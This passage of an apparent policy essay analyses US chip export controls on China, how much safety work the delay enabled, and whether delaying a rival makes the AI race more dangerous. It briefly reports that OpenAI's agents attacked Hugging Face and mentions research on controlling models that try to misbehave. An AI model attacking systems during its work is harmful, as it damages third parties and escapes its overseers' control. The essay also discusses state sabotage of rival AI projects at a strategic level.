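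The two governments reached these understandings both when Washington was tightening the controls and after it had eased them. The controls evidently don't prevent modest cooperation, but there is no sign that they led to any. None of the understandings limits what either country can build. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

### How Beijing sees the controls and calls to slow down

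Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold back China's development. Sinocism reports that in October 2025 the Commerce Ministry's spokeswoman, He Yongqian, said that since 2022 the United States had repeatedly restricted chip sales and coerced other countries into "suppressing and containing China". The foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule a typical case of economic coercion. The day before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*.

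Chinese officials are also suspicious of American calls to slow AI down. When Amodei proposed a slower pace in a September 2026 essay, the state-run Global Times called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a senior Chinese security official published an essay the day after Amodei's, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

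Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. But he also warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking machines. To a Chinese official, this could look like a proposal for both countries to slow down while only China remains under sanctions.

Despite these complaints, Beijing was willing to talk. Xi went to Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, and on 28 September Guo called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He added that the United Nations should have a central role. Xi has also presented China as a leader in open-source AI and called for a governance framework among developing countries. Beijing may therefore want an agreement that spreads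 AI widely, whereas American supporters of a slowdown want one that restricts the most dangerous systems. These aims would conflict over open-weight models.

Chinese analysts expect little from summits. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but told The Straits Times that it would not change America's choice to compete with China. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington needs to take concrete steps to deal with the problems its new rules have created. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China has learned to keep its side of a bargain "step by step" rather than all at once. If Washington takes the same approach to chip controls, both sides might trade small concessions, but each will be reluctant to make a large one first.

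Some supporters of the controls argue that the damage to trust has already happened, so keeping them does little further harm. China's reaction in November suggests that each new restriction still harms diplomatic relations. In the short term, however, the new rule may have made Beijing keener to talk. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the spiral of additional controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. This supports the idea that a rival will negotiate to avoid falling further behind, although Beijing seems to want fewer controls rather than slower AI.

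China can also apply pressure. CNN cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Chinese exports of rare earths to the United States are still about 75 per cent below their level before China restricted them. If each country offers to lift restrictions that hurt the other, they may trade chips for minerals again and leave out AI safety.

### Cooperating while "holding the line"

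Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In his November essay, he welcomes the incident channel and further cooperation. This policy is consistent as long as China can gain from an agreement without relief from the controls. Both countries benefit if they can tell an accident from an attack, or if they keep biological weapons out of terrorists' hands. Neither has to give up part of its position in AI, so Washington doesn't need to offer Beijing concessions to take part.

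A joint limit on the most capable models is harder to reconcile with keeping the controls. China would have to stop while behind and accept continued restrictions on the chips it needs to catch up, as the Soviet Union would have had to accept an American monopoly until the United States was satisfied. Beijing might agree if it were frightened enough of AI or convinced that it would otherwise fall much further behind. So far its officials have shown some concern about losing control of AI, but no willingness to accept such terms. Washington can trade the controls for Chinese concessions only if it is willing to relax them, and they will lose their value in such a trade anyway if Chinese chipmakers catch up, as Amodei himself has predicted they will.

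It could still make sense for Washington to keep the chip controls as an opening position in negotiations and say publicly which limits and inspections would lead it to relax them. Amodei's stated plan doesn't include such an offer. He has a reason to leave it out, since he sees the controls as protection against a dangerous Chinese lead, and an agreement might collapse after China had received the chips.

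The United States could also offer to slow its own companies down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Congress could require a short wait between models whatever China did, because that would make American AI safer, and lengthen it only if China accepted similar limits and inspections. China would benefit from the longer wait because American developers would pull ahead more slowly, and the United States could end it if China cheated. The United States would give up part of its lead, but it could keep the chip controls and still offer China something it wants.

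## Was the time gained since 2022 used?

Most proposals to use a lead over China for safety, such as a legally required wait between models, date from 2025 or later, but the first chip rule dates from October 2022. Governments, companies and researchers have therefore had four years to use whatever time the controls gained, and much of what they did is public.

### What counts as using the time

The time counts as used if people finished work that reduces a risk from AI before the rival caught up. A declaration that nobody acts on doesn't reduce any risk, and a patch is too late if attackers have already exploited the flaw.

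Work can meet all these conditions even if the delay had nothing to do with it. The delay made a difference only if it led people to do the work, or if the rival's model would otherwise have appeared before they finished. If a Chinese model appeared in month *R* and the controls had delayed it by *d* months, the delay let people finish in time only if they finished between month *R* − *d* and month *R*. Anything they finished earlier would have been in time without the delay.

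The release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January 2025 naturally divides the time since 2022 into two periods. On many tests, R1 came close to o1, which OpenAI had released in preview four months earlier. Unless DeepSeek would have overtaken OpenAI without the controls, the controls can have delayed R1 by at most four months. So if R1 was the deadline, the delay could have helped only work finished between September 2024 and January 2025 to meet it.

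### What the designers of the controls wanted

Few of the officials who designed the controls seem to have been trying to buy time for safety work. McGuire, who worked on technology at the White House under President Biden, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that the aim was the largest possible lead. He and his colleagues considered managing AI jointly with China, as some people in AI safety wanted, but rejected the idea because they thought it "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage and didn't expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith.

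The official justification was narrower still, since it was about Chinese weapons. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interviewer asked Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, whether officials in 2022 had also been thinking about powerful general-purpose models of the future. Buchanan said he had long been convinced that such models mattered for national security, but he wouldn't speak for his colleagues.

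Some people in the industry hoped the controls would decide the race. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that the head of a major AI company told him it didn't matter if the controls leaked, because they only had to slow China for three or four years. By then, the executive said, AI would be improving itself and the race would be over.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan says that America's lead in computing power "buys us time", but that "we get zero points" if Americans don't use it. He means that the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use the time to adopt AI. He points out that Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it in the Second. He was worried about American adoption, partly because the National Security Agency's chief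 AI officer had been fired.

Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the controls with Buchanan and McGuire, later became Anthropic's head of national security. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the Biden administration had not acted fast enough to maintain and extend the lead. He was criticizing the size of the lead rather than how it had been used. In February 2025, after R1 was released, Amodei suggested that America might spend six months of a two-year lead on safety, which was one of the first clear plans to use the time that way.

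Hardly any of the safety work since 2022 was planned as a way to use the time gained by chip controls. Britain and the European Union did some of the most important work, but they did not write the American chip rules and had their own reasons for worrying about AI. The work can still count as using the time, because a useful test or law protects people regardless of why it was made.

### Safety research has grown, and so has everything else

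*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine-learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of the total in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, and their share grew especially fast between 2023 and 2024. The number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999 over the same period, even though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place in 2026. But these figures imply that the total also grew, from about 3,000 papers to about 12,000, so the conferences added about eight papers on other subjects for every additional safety paper.

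The classifier read only titles and abstracts, and much safety research appears in blog posts and company reports. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, defines safety more broadly but compares it with all AI research. By that measure, safety was only about 2 per cent of the total, although the number of safety articles more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. The unusually fast growth in 2023 fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 much better than it fits chip controls, which few researchers outside the chip industry would have noticed.

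Chinese researchers have increased their safety work too. ETO's *AI safety* page shows that the yearly number of English-language safety articles with a Chinese author rose by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 per cent for American authors, although Americans still published more. Chip controls did not stop this academic work, whatever their effect on Chinese developers.

The number of people working full-time at AI safety organisations rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, although such counts miss many academics. Staff working on policy and advocacy increased fivefold, while technical staff only doubled.

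The gap between safety and capability is much wider in funding. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, implies that donors gave about $217 million to AI safety in 2025. James (2026), in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*, reports that investors put about $70 billion into generative AI companies in the second quarter of 2026, half as much as in the previous quarter. At the 2025 rate, donors would have given about $54 million in those three months, or $1 for every $1,300 from investors.

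Donations are now rising quickly. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is more than doubling its donations in 2026, and the foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI is becoming a major donor. Apart from that foundation, the big donors are mostly people who were already worried about AI years ago. Even if total donations tripled in 2026, investors would still provide about $430 for each dollar donated.

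This comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Investors' money also pays for sales staff and for running existing models, while the figure for donations leaves out government institutes and safety teams inside companies. If companies spent 1 per cent of that $70 billion on safety, that would be $700 million, more than three times what donors gave in all of 2025. Companies' own spending on safety therefore matters most, but outsiders have no reliable way to measure it.

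In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It broke up the team responsible less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

More research counts as using the time only if it reduces a risk, and safety papers have been spread unevenly across subjects. Of the 2,328 that the conferences have accepted since 2019, 657 were about interpretability and only 9 were about control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave. Control seems to have deserved more attention, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although researchers have published more about it outside these conferences.

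### October 2022 to January 2025

Britain was the first country to build a large government team to examine the most advanced models. It announced £100 million for a taskforce in April 2023 and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute took time to hire researchers and build tests, but it could do both before any very dangerous model existed.

In the same month, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration didn't limit what anyone could build. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Zhipu, now Z.AI, was one of the 16. Outsiders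 could judge the companies against these promises, but the companies faced no penalty for breaking them. In 2026, Anthropic loosened its own promise to hold back dangerous models.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results. Training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that, so the rule was written for later models. Officials proposed a regular reporting system in September 2024 but never completed it. Buchanan told CSIS that agencies had met every deadline in the order, but much of what it required was reports and guidelines, which reduce risk only if somebody acts on them.

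The US AI Safety Institute came closer to doing that. It had no power over companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it examine their models before release. Buchanan said company employees welcomed the help because government scientists knew more than they did about subjects like biological weapons. In November 2024, institutes and similar bodies from ten governments met in San Francisco to begin work on common technical standards.

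The delay made no practical difference to the institute's test of o1 or the ten-government meeting, though both took place between September 2024 and January 2025, when it could have helped people finish work before R1's release. The institute was testing an American model before its release, so its deadline was OpenAI's launch date. If DeepSeek had released R1 that autumn, the institute would have had just as long to test o1.

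A presidential memorandum of October 2024 had more to do with China. It directed agencies to adopt AI for national security and offered AI companies help in protecting their models against spies. Biden left office three months after the memorandum, and Buchanan said in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that the administration had little time to build on it. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day, 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1.

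### February 2025 to November 2026

The United States lost some of the work it had already done when the presidency changed hands. A 2024 framework was to require federally funded researchers, from late April 2025, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. Within two weeks of that date, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. In February 2025, the United States and Britain had also declined to sign the final declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

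Both countries kept their institutes, however, renaming them the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. The institutes have become much more useful as models have become more dangerous. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra gave network defenders an independent warning, and the two institutes' tests of Chinese models are among the best evidence of how large the American lead is.

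Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says both institutes and the EU's AI Office still need outside experts even for their basic tasks. It warns that without better tests, their legal mandates will produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to fill this gap.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to know whether the Commission will use these powers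 against a leading company.

US states have acted instead of Congress. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. Since January 2026, the new act has required large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's similar act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed one too. The California and New York acts mostly help outsiders notice careless behaviour, since they do not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

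These laws may have little effect on the Chinese developers that the controls slow down. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and California's act applies above 10²⁶. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with less than half the EU threshold, so developers short of chips can build capable models while staying below both thresholds. The Commission can still classify a model below the EU threshold as posing a systemic risk, but California's act has no such provision.

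Companies also did more in this period than before. Anthropic used its early access to Mythos Preview to start Project Glasswing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI held back training or releases for weeks at a time. The US and China agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it.

### Which work needed the delay?

| What was done | When it took effect | Did it need the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in safety research | Mainly from 2023 | No sign of it; ChatGPT is a likelier cause |
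| UK institute | November 2023 | No; its deadlines came from American releases |
| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | No; China signed it too |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | No |
| US institute | Company agreements in August 2024 | No, for its tests of American models |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024, with policies due by February 2025 | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | No; the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 |
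| State laws | California in January 2026, New York in January 2027 | Probably not, though a lead may have made them easier to defend |
| Project Glasswing | April 2026 | Not to begin, but it gave defenders longer before GLM-5.3 |
| Company pauses | August 2026 onwards | Not OpenAI's, which followed incidents; possibly Anthropic's in November |
| US–China dialogue | May 2026 onwards | No sign of it |

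The entry for state laws is the most debatable. Opponents of AI legislation often say that if America slows down, China will overtake it. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that this argument was "absolutely correct", and that export controls might be the only way around it. If he is right, lawmakers had more freedom to act because China was further behind. But if Astral Codex Ten is right about how small a burden such rules are, California could have passed its act even if America's lead had been much smaller.

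Project Glasswing is the clearest case where timing mattered, because defenders may have had only about four months before GLM-5.3 arrived. If the controls accounted for one of those months, maintainers gained time for about a hundred more open-source patches. Anthropic would presumably have started the project even without the controls, since it was worried about criminals as well as China.

### Was the time wasted?

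People who think the time was wasted can point to US policy. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, the DNA rule barely began, and the federal government still relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. California's veto alone set lawmakers back a year, probably longer than the export controls have delayed any Chinese model.

Officials also had trouble deciding what to do. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, the journalist Ezra Klein complained to Buchanan that people kept describing AI as momentous but couldn't explain what the government should do about it, except perhaps control chips. Buchanan replied that it was reasonable to see a powerful technology coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He called the chip controls a good thing to do early "to buy the space" and said the administration had built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute so its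 successors could manage the technology.

This is a reasonable defence of waiting to write detailed rules, but it doesn't explain why so much basic preparation was left undone. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to be useful doesn't explain it either. In October 2022, governments could have started replacing old control computers in power stations, paying volunteers to maintain important software, and requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. None of this required waiting for a dangerous model, and most of it would have been worthwhile even if AI had stopped improving.

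Buchanan's claim to have laid foundations is stronger, although the best examples are outside his administration. Britain's institute had two and a half years to recruit staff and build tests before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a team founded that spring could not have done the same job. The Pentagon's research agency ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and many of the resulting tools are now free to use. The automated researchers of 2026 also built on alignment work from 2023. The foundations in Washington were weaker because so much of Biden's policy rested on an order that his successor could cancel with a signature.

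On balance, people seem to have used a fair amount of the time since 2022 but very little of the delay, because almost all the work in the table would have happened on much the same dates without the controls. This isn't surprising, since institutions take a long time to build. More than five years passed between the Commission proposing the AI Act and first gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. A delay of one to seven months will rarely decide whether a law takes effect in time, but it can help people who are already making repairs when a rival gets close.

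## Does delaying a rival make the race more intense?

If chip controls have led to so little extra safety work, even a small harmful side effect could cancel their benefit. A three-month delay does net harm once it raises the yearly risk from China by more than about 2.6 per cent of its starting level. Critics of the controls warn that China might build its own chips sooner, or that its developers might skip safety tests to catch up. They also warn that Washington might speed up because it thinks it can win outright, and that Beijing might sabotage American projects it can't match.

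### China builds its own chips

The most common objection is that the controls push China to do without American technology. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) argues that this has already happened. Five years ago, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market for AI chips, and Chinese developers wrote their software for its programming platform, CUDA. Once Washington could cut off the supply at any time, Chinese firms began investing in alternatives they could control. Huawei gained most, because the controls protected it from foreign competition and brought it customers. Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. He accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects, but expects them to leave the United States with a stronger competitor.

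China's drive for self-reliance began long before the controls. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites an industry estimate that the Chinese government is putting well over $150 billion into semiconductors between 2014 and 2030. Washington issued its first chip rule in October 2022, eight years into that programme.

There are signs that the controls still sped up China's push to make its own chips. In early 2025, Chinese investment in chips fell slightly overall, but spending on semiconductor equipment rose by more than 53 per cent. That February, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was less worried than before about making advanced chips at home. He said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank,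 told the Cipher Brief that this date might be realistic for older chips, but not for the advanced ones used to train AI.

Chinese developers still depend heavily on American chips. Before the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, 80,000 Hours expected American chips to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. Huawei could get Chinese-made memory for only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips. Many developers use both countries' hardware. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad.

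Beijing has pushed its companies towards Chinese chips too. In November 2025, ZDNet Korea, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company, but regulators had barred it from using them in new data centres. New data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. Selling China more American chips would not restore the dependence that Castro misses, because the Chinese government no longer wants it.

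Tighter controls can still increase demand for Chinese chips. An opinion column in the Hindustan Times argues that renting Nvidia chips abroad drew Chinese AI developers away from China's chip plants. If so, the November rule returns some of that business to those plants. Moonshot's plan to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, reported a week after the rule took effect, is a small example.

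Castro is therefore probably right that the controls have accelerated Chinese chipmaking, although he overstates their role in starting it. That acceleration would later reduce American influence over Chinese AI. If, to use invented dates, the controls bring Chinese self-sufficiency in AI chips forward from 2038 to 2035, Washington loses three years in which it could have slowed Chinese developers. That is a good trade if the most dangerous capabilities arrive before 2035, but a bad one if they arrive between 2035 and 2038. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

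### Chinese developers test less

A developer that is behind and short of chips could save time and computing power by testing its models less. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei already expects Chinese projects to "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". But if Chinese developers would be careless even without a delay, then the delay isn't the cause.

Chinese developers have made more safety commitments as chip controls have tightened. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to carry out a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, though it deals mostly with political and illegal content. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from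 advanced models, including loss of control. The chip shortage evidently didn't prevent any of this, but making commitments and writing frameworks requires hardly any chips.

Chinese developers have a weaker testing record. Anthropic found that few of the leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. We can infer little from this about the effect of the US chip controls, because there is no earlier period to compare it with. The US issued the first chip rule less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Chinese companies have developed nearly all their modern chatbots under the controls.

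The cost of testing doesn't explain much either. Tests for catastrophic risks that take up 0.1 per cent of a leading American developer's training budget would take up 1.6 per cent of a Chinese budget a sixteenth as large. But a Chinese company that skipped the tests would gain only days or weeks, and it still wouldn't have enough chips to train a much larger model.

Chip shortages have changed how Chinese companies release models, but they haven't always made them hurry. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that DeepSeek delayed a launch in 2025 to avoid the slow service that users of Moonshot's Kimi K2 had complained about. In November 2026, with its flagship late, Z.AI released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4. The Business Times reports that Z.AI built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the size planned for the flagship.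 Developers short of chips may increasingly improve old models while they wait to train new ones. No published figures show whether Z.AI tested GLM-5.4 for as long as its earlier models or for much less time.

Mint also gives chip shortages as one reason Chinese companies release open-weight models. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can let other firms run its model instead, including American ones that can buy Nvidia's best chips. This is the clearest way the controls may have made Chinese AI more dangerous, because an open release can't be undone. But companies also release open-weight models for other reasons. Free models win users, and Meta released the weights of its Llama models even though it could buy all the chips it wanted.

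There is some experimental evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew exactly when it would finish.

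Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful if the greatest possible risk was 90 per cent rather than 60, but found no difference. They then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to each other. A player whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice had about 80 per cent higher odds of making one too. When both had just played safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing the unsafe option by about a quarter.

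That last result is fragile. It was only just statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice, and not significant otherwise. For players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too. Above all, an unsafe choice always made a player faster in the game, but a Chinese developer without enough chips can't make up for the shortage by cancelling its safety tests.

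The claim that delay makes Chinese developers cut corners is therefore plausible but unproven, except perhaps for open-weight releases. They could save more time in other ways, such as letting AI systems do research with little supervision, which would be much more serious than publishing fewer test results.

### Washington thinks it can win

A leader can hurry because it fears losing a short lead, or because it hopes to turn a long lead into a permanent advantage. Delaying the rival should make the leader less afraid of being overtaken, but it could also give it more hope of staying ahead permanently.

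David Sacks's remark that "every month counts" expresses fear, since he thought the lead was short. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed it more strongly on 8 September 2026, when he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." If officials believe this, a longer lead should make them less anxious and more willing to accept safety rules.

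The hope of winning is a stronger motive for people who think AI will soon improve itself. The AI executive who told Sebastian Mallaby that the controls only had to slow China for three or four years expected the race to be over by then. On that view, delay makes victory possible, and stopping to do safety work could lose it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that must choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. It suggests that a front-runner might be more inclined to race if it is sure of winning, but that uncertainty about the technology leaves neither side sure.

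Officials' statements don't seem to depend much on the size of the lead. Sacks thought it was under a year and wanted to go faster. Later in September, President Trump put it at a year or more and said there would be no brakes. Some of these statements also serve other purposes. The Straits Times reports that Bessent appeared to be answering Americans who object to data centres being built near their homes. Sacks said every month counted, but as a White House adviser he pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, which would have shortened the lead.

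The companies' behaviour suggests that a longer lead doesn't make them speed up. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in the same autumn that reports described Chinese models falling further behind. It may have had other reasons, but the widening gap clearly didn't make it rush. So far there is more evidence that American leaders use the race to justify speed than that a longer lead makes American developers go faster.

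### Sabotage

A state that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state's attempt to dominate others through AI would provoke preventive sabotage. Rivals would have a reason to act before a superintelligent system was finished, because the leader could either lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and threaten their survival.

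Governments could covertly degrade a rival's training run, attack a data centre's computers or, in the extreme case, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. They think it could be stable, because a government that expects sabotage may not try to dominate. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would provoke each level of response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

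The main doubt is whether anyone could tell when to carry out the threat. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves a little at a time, and no single model marks the start of a bid for dominance. A rival that acts too early risks war by attacking an ordinary commercial project, while one that waits may be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves include defining these thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" that technical fixes alone can't solve. In 2025, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a response on what would have to change before the threat met the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites his response among several differing views.

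Sabotage might also achieve little. Several American companies build frontier models in many data centres, and a developer can keep copies of its weights at other sites. Damage to one site would probably delay only one company and give the US government a reason to retaliate.

Chip controls may not make sabotage more likely. China's reason to attack depends mainly on how close American developers are to a decisive advantage, and delaying Chinese developers doesn't bring American developers any closer to one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a similar result from Bas and Coe's model of arms races, in which the estimated time until a state finishes a weapon predicts a preventive war better than the fact that it is building one. However, the attacker in that model is the stronger state, and a weaker one has more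 to fear from retaliation.

The controls affect China's alternatives. Waiting, rather than taking a drastic step such as attacking Taiwan, makes sense for Beijing only if it expects to catch up, and a delay of a few months is unlikely to change that expectation. China also has less drastic ways to respond. Victor Gao, of the Center for China and Globalization, said that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, but the means he mentioned were Chinese leadership in AI and control over rare earths.

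### Why a wider gap might calm a race

Economists studied patent races between companies long before the chip controls. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) model two competitors who choose how much effort to make, while luck affects how quickly they progress. In their main model, which has one dimension, one side's advance is the other's setback, as in a tug of war. They find that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap between them shrinks. The same results hold under certain conditions in a second model with two dimensions.

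When two rivals are level, a little more effort can decide who wins. When one is far ahead, it will probably win anyway, so neither gains much from extra effort. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* reaches a more extreme result, in which firms compete vigorously when nearly even but the others drop out once one gets far enough ahead. If AI development works this way, delaying China should make both countries race less intensely.

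Neither result bears directly on safety, because effort in these models is costly but not dangerous. The models also describe companies that race for a prize and can abandon it when it becomes too expensive. A Chinese developer can make money with the second-best AI model by selling it cheaply, and its government won't abandon a technology that it considers vital to national security. China's heavy spending on chips also suggests that it isn't about to drop out.

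People in a laboratory experiment didn't behave as Harris and Vickers predicted either. In *Racing with uncertainty*, which borrows its title from their paper, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The gap mostly didn't affect investment as the theory predicted, and competition didn't fade as the gap widened. With such limited support, the theory is a weak basis for expecting a longer American lead to make the race less intense.

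### What each side knows

Emery-Xu and colleagues add the risk of a disaster to the race. In their model, which is close to the one by Armstrong and colleagues, two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each state's performance, *k*, is its capability minus its level of safety. The winner's precautions determine the risk of a disaster, which would harm both states.

The difference is that the state with the better performance doesn't always win. If state *i* performs at *k*ᵢ and its rival at *k*ⱼ, the chance that *i* wins is

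1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ))),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is what they call decisiveness. When *m* is low, luck matters a great deal. When it is very high, the slightest advantage wins. The table uses this formula to show how many percentage points a state adds to its chance of winning if it gives up 0.1 of safety while its rival changes nothing.

| Position before the change | Gain when *m* is 1 | Gain when *m* is 6 |
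|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival | 2.5 points | 14.6 points |
| Ahead by 0.5 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Behind by 0.5 | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |

Cutting corners is tempting in a decisive race mainly when the two sides are close, and it brings little benefit in a race that depends largely on luck, however close they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues accordingly find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that if both states know each other's capabilities and the race is completely decisive, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead, as in the earlier model. Under those conditions, delaying the rival makes the race safer.

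But this depends on both sides knowing the size of the gap. If each state knows only its own capability, the leader can't relax, because it doesn't know it is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the two situations and find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they discover they are close. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6.

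Two examples from the Cold War show how a country can speed up when it thinks a rival is ahead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States, which turned out to be close behind, rushed to launch its own within four months. Also that October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40. The Americans had hurried to overcome a Soviet lead that didn't exist, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000 of the missiles.

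The AI race has features of both cases. Anybody can test a released model, and the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's success in January 2025 "AI's Sputnik moment". But companies keep their best models private for months, and people with a stake in the answer describe the gap in very different ways. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, for example, has said China is "nanoseconds behind". If officials believe him, a real delay of several months will not make them calmer.

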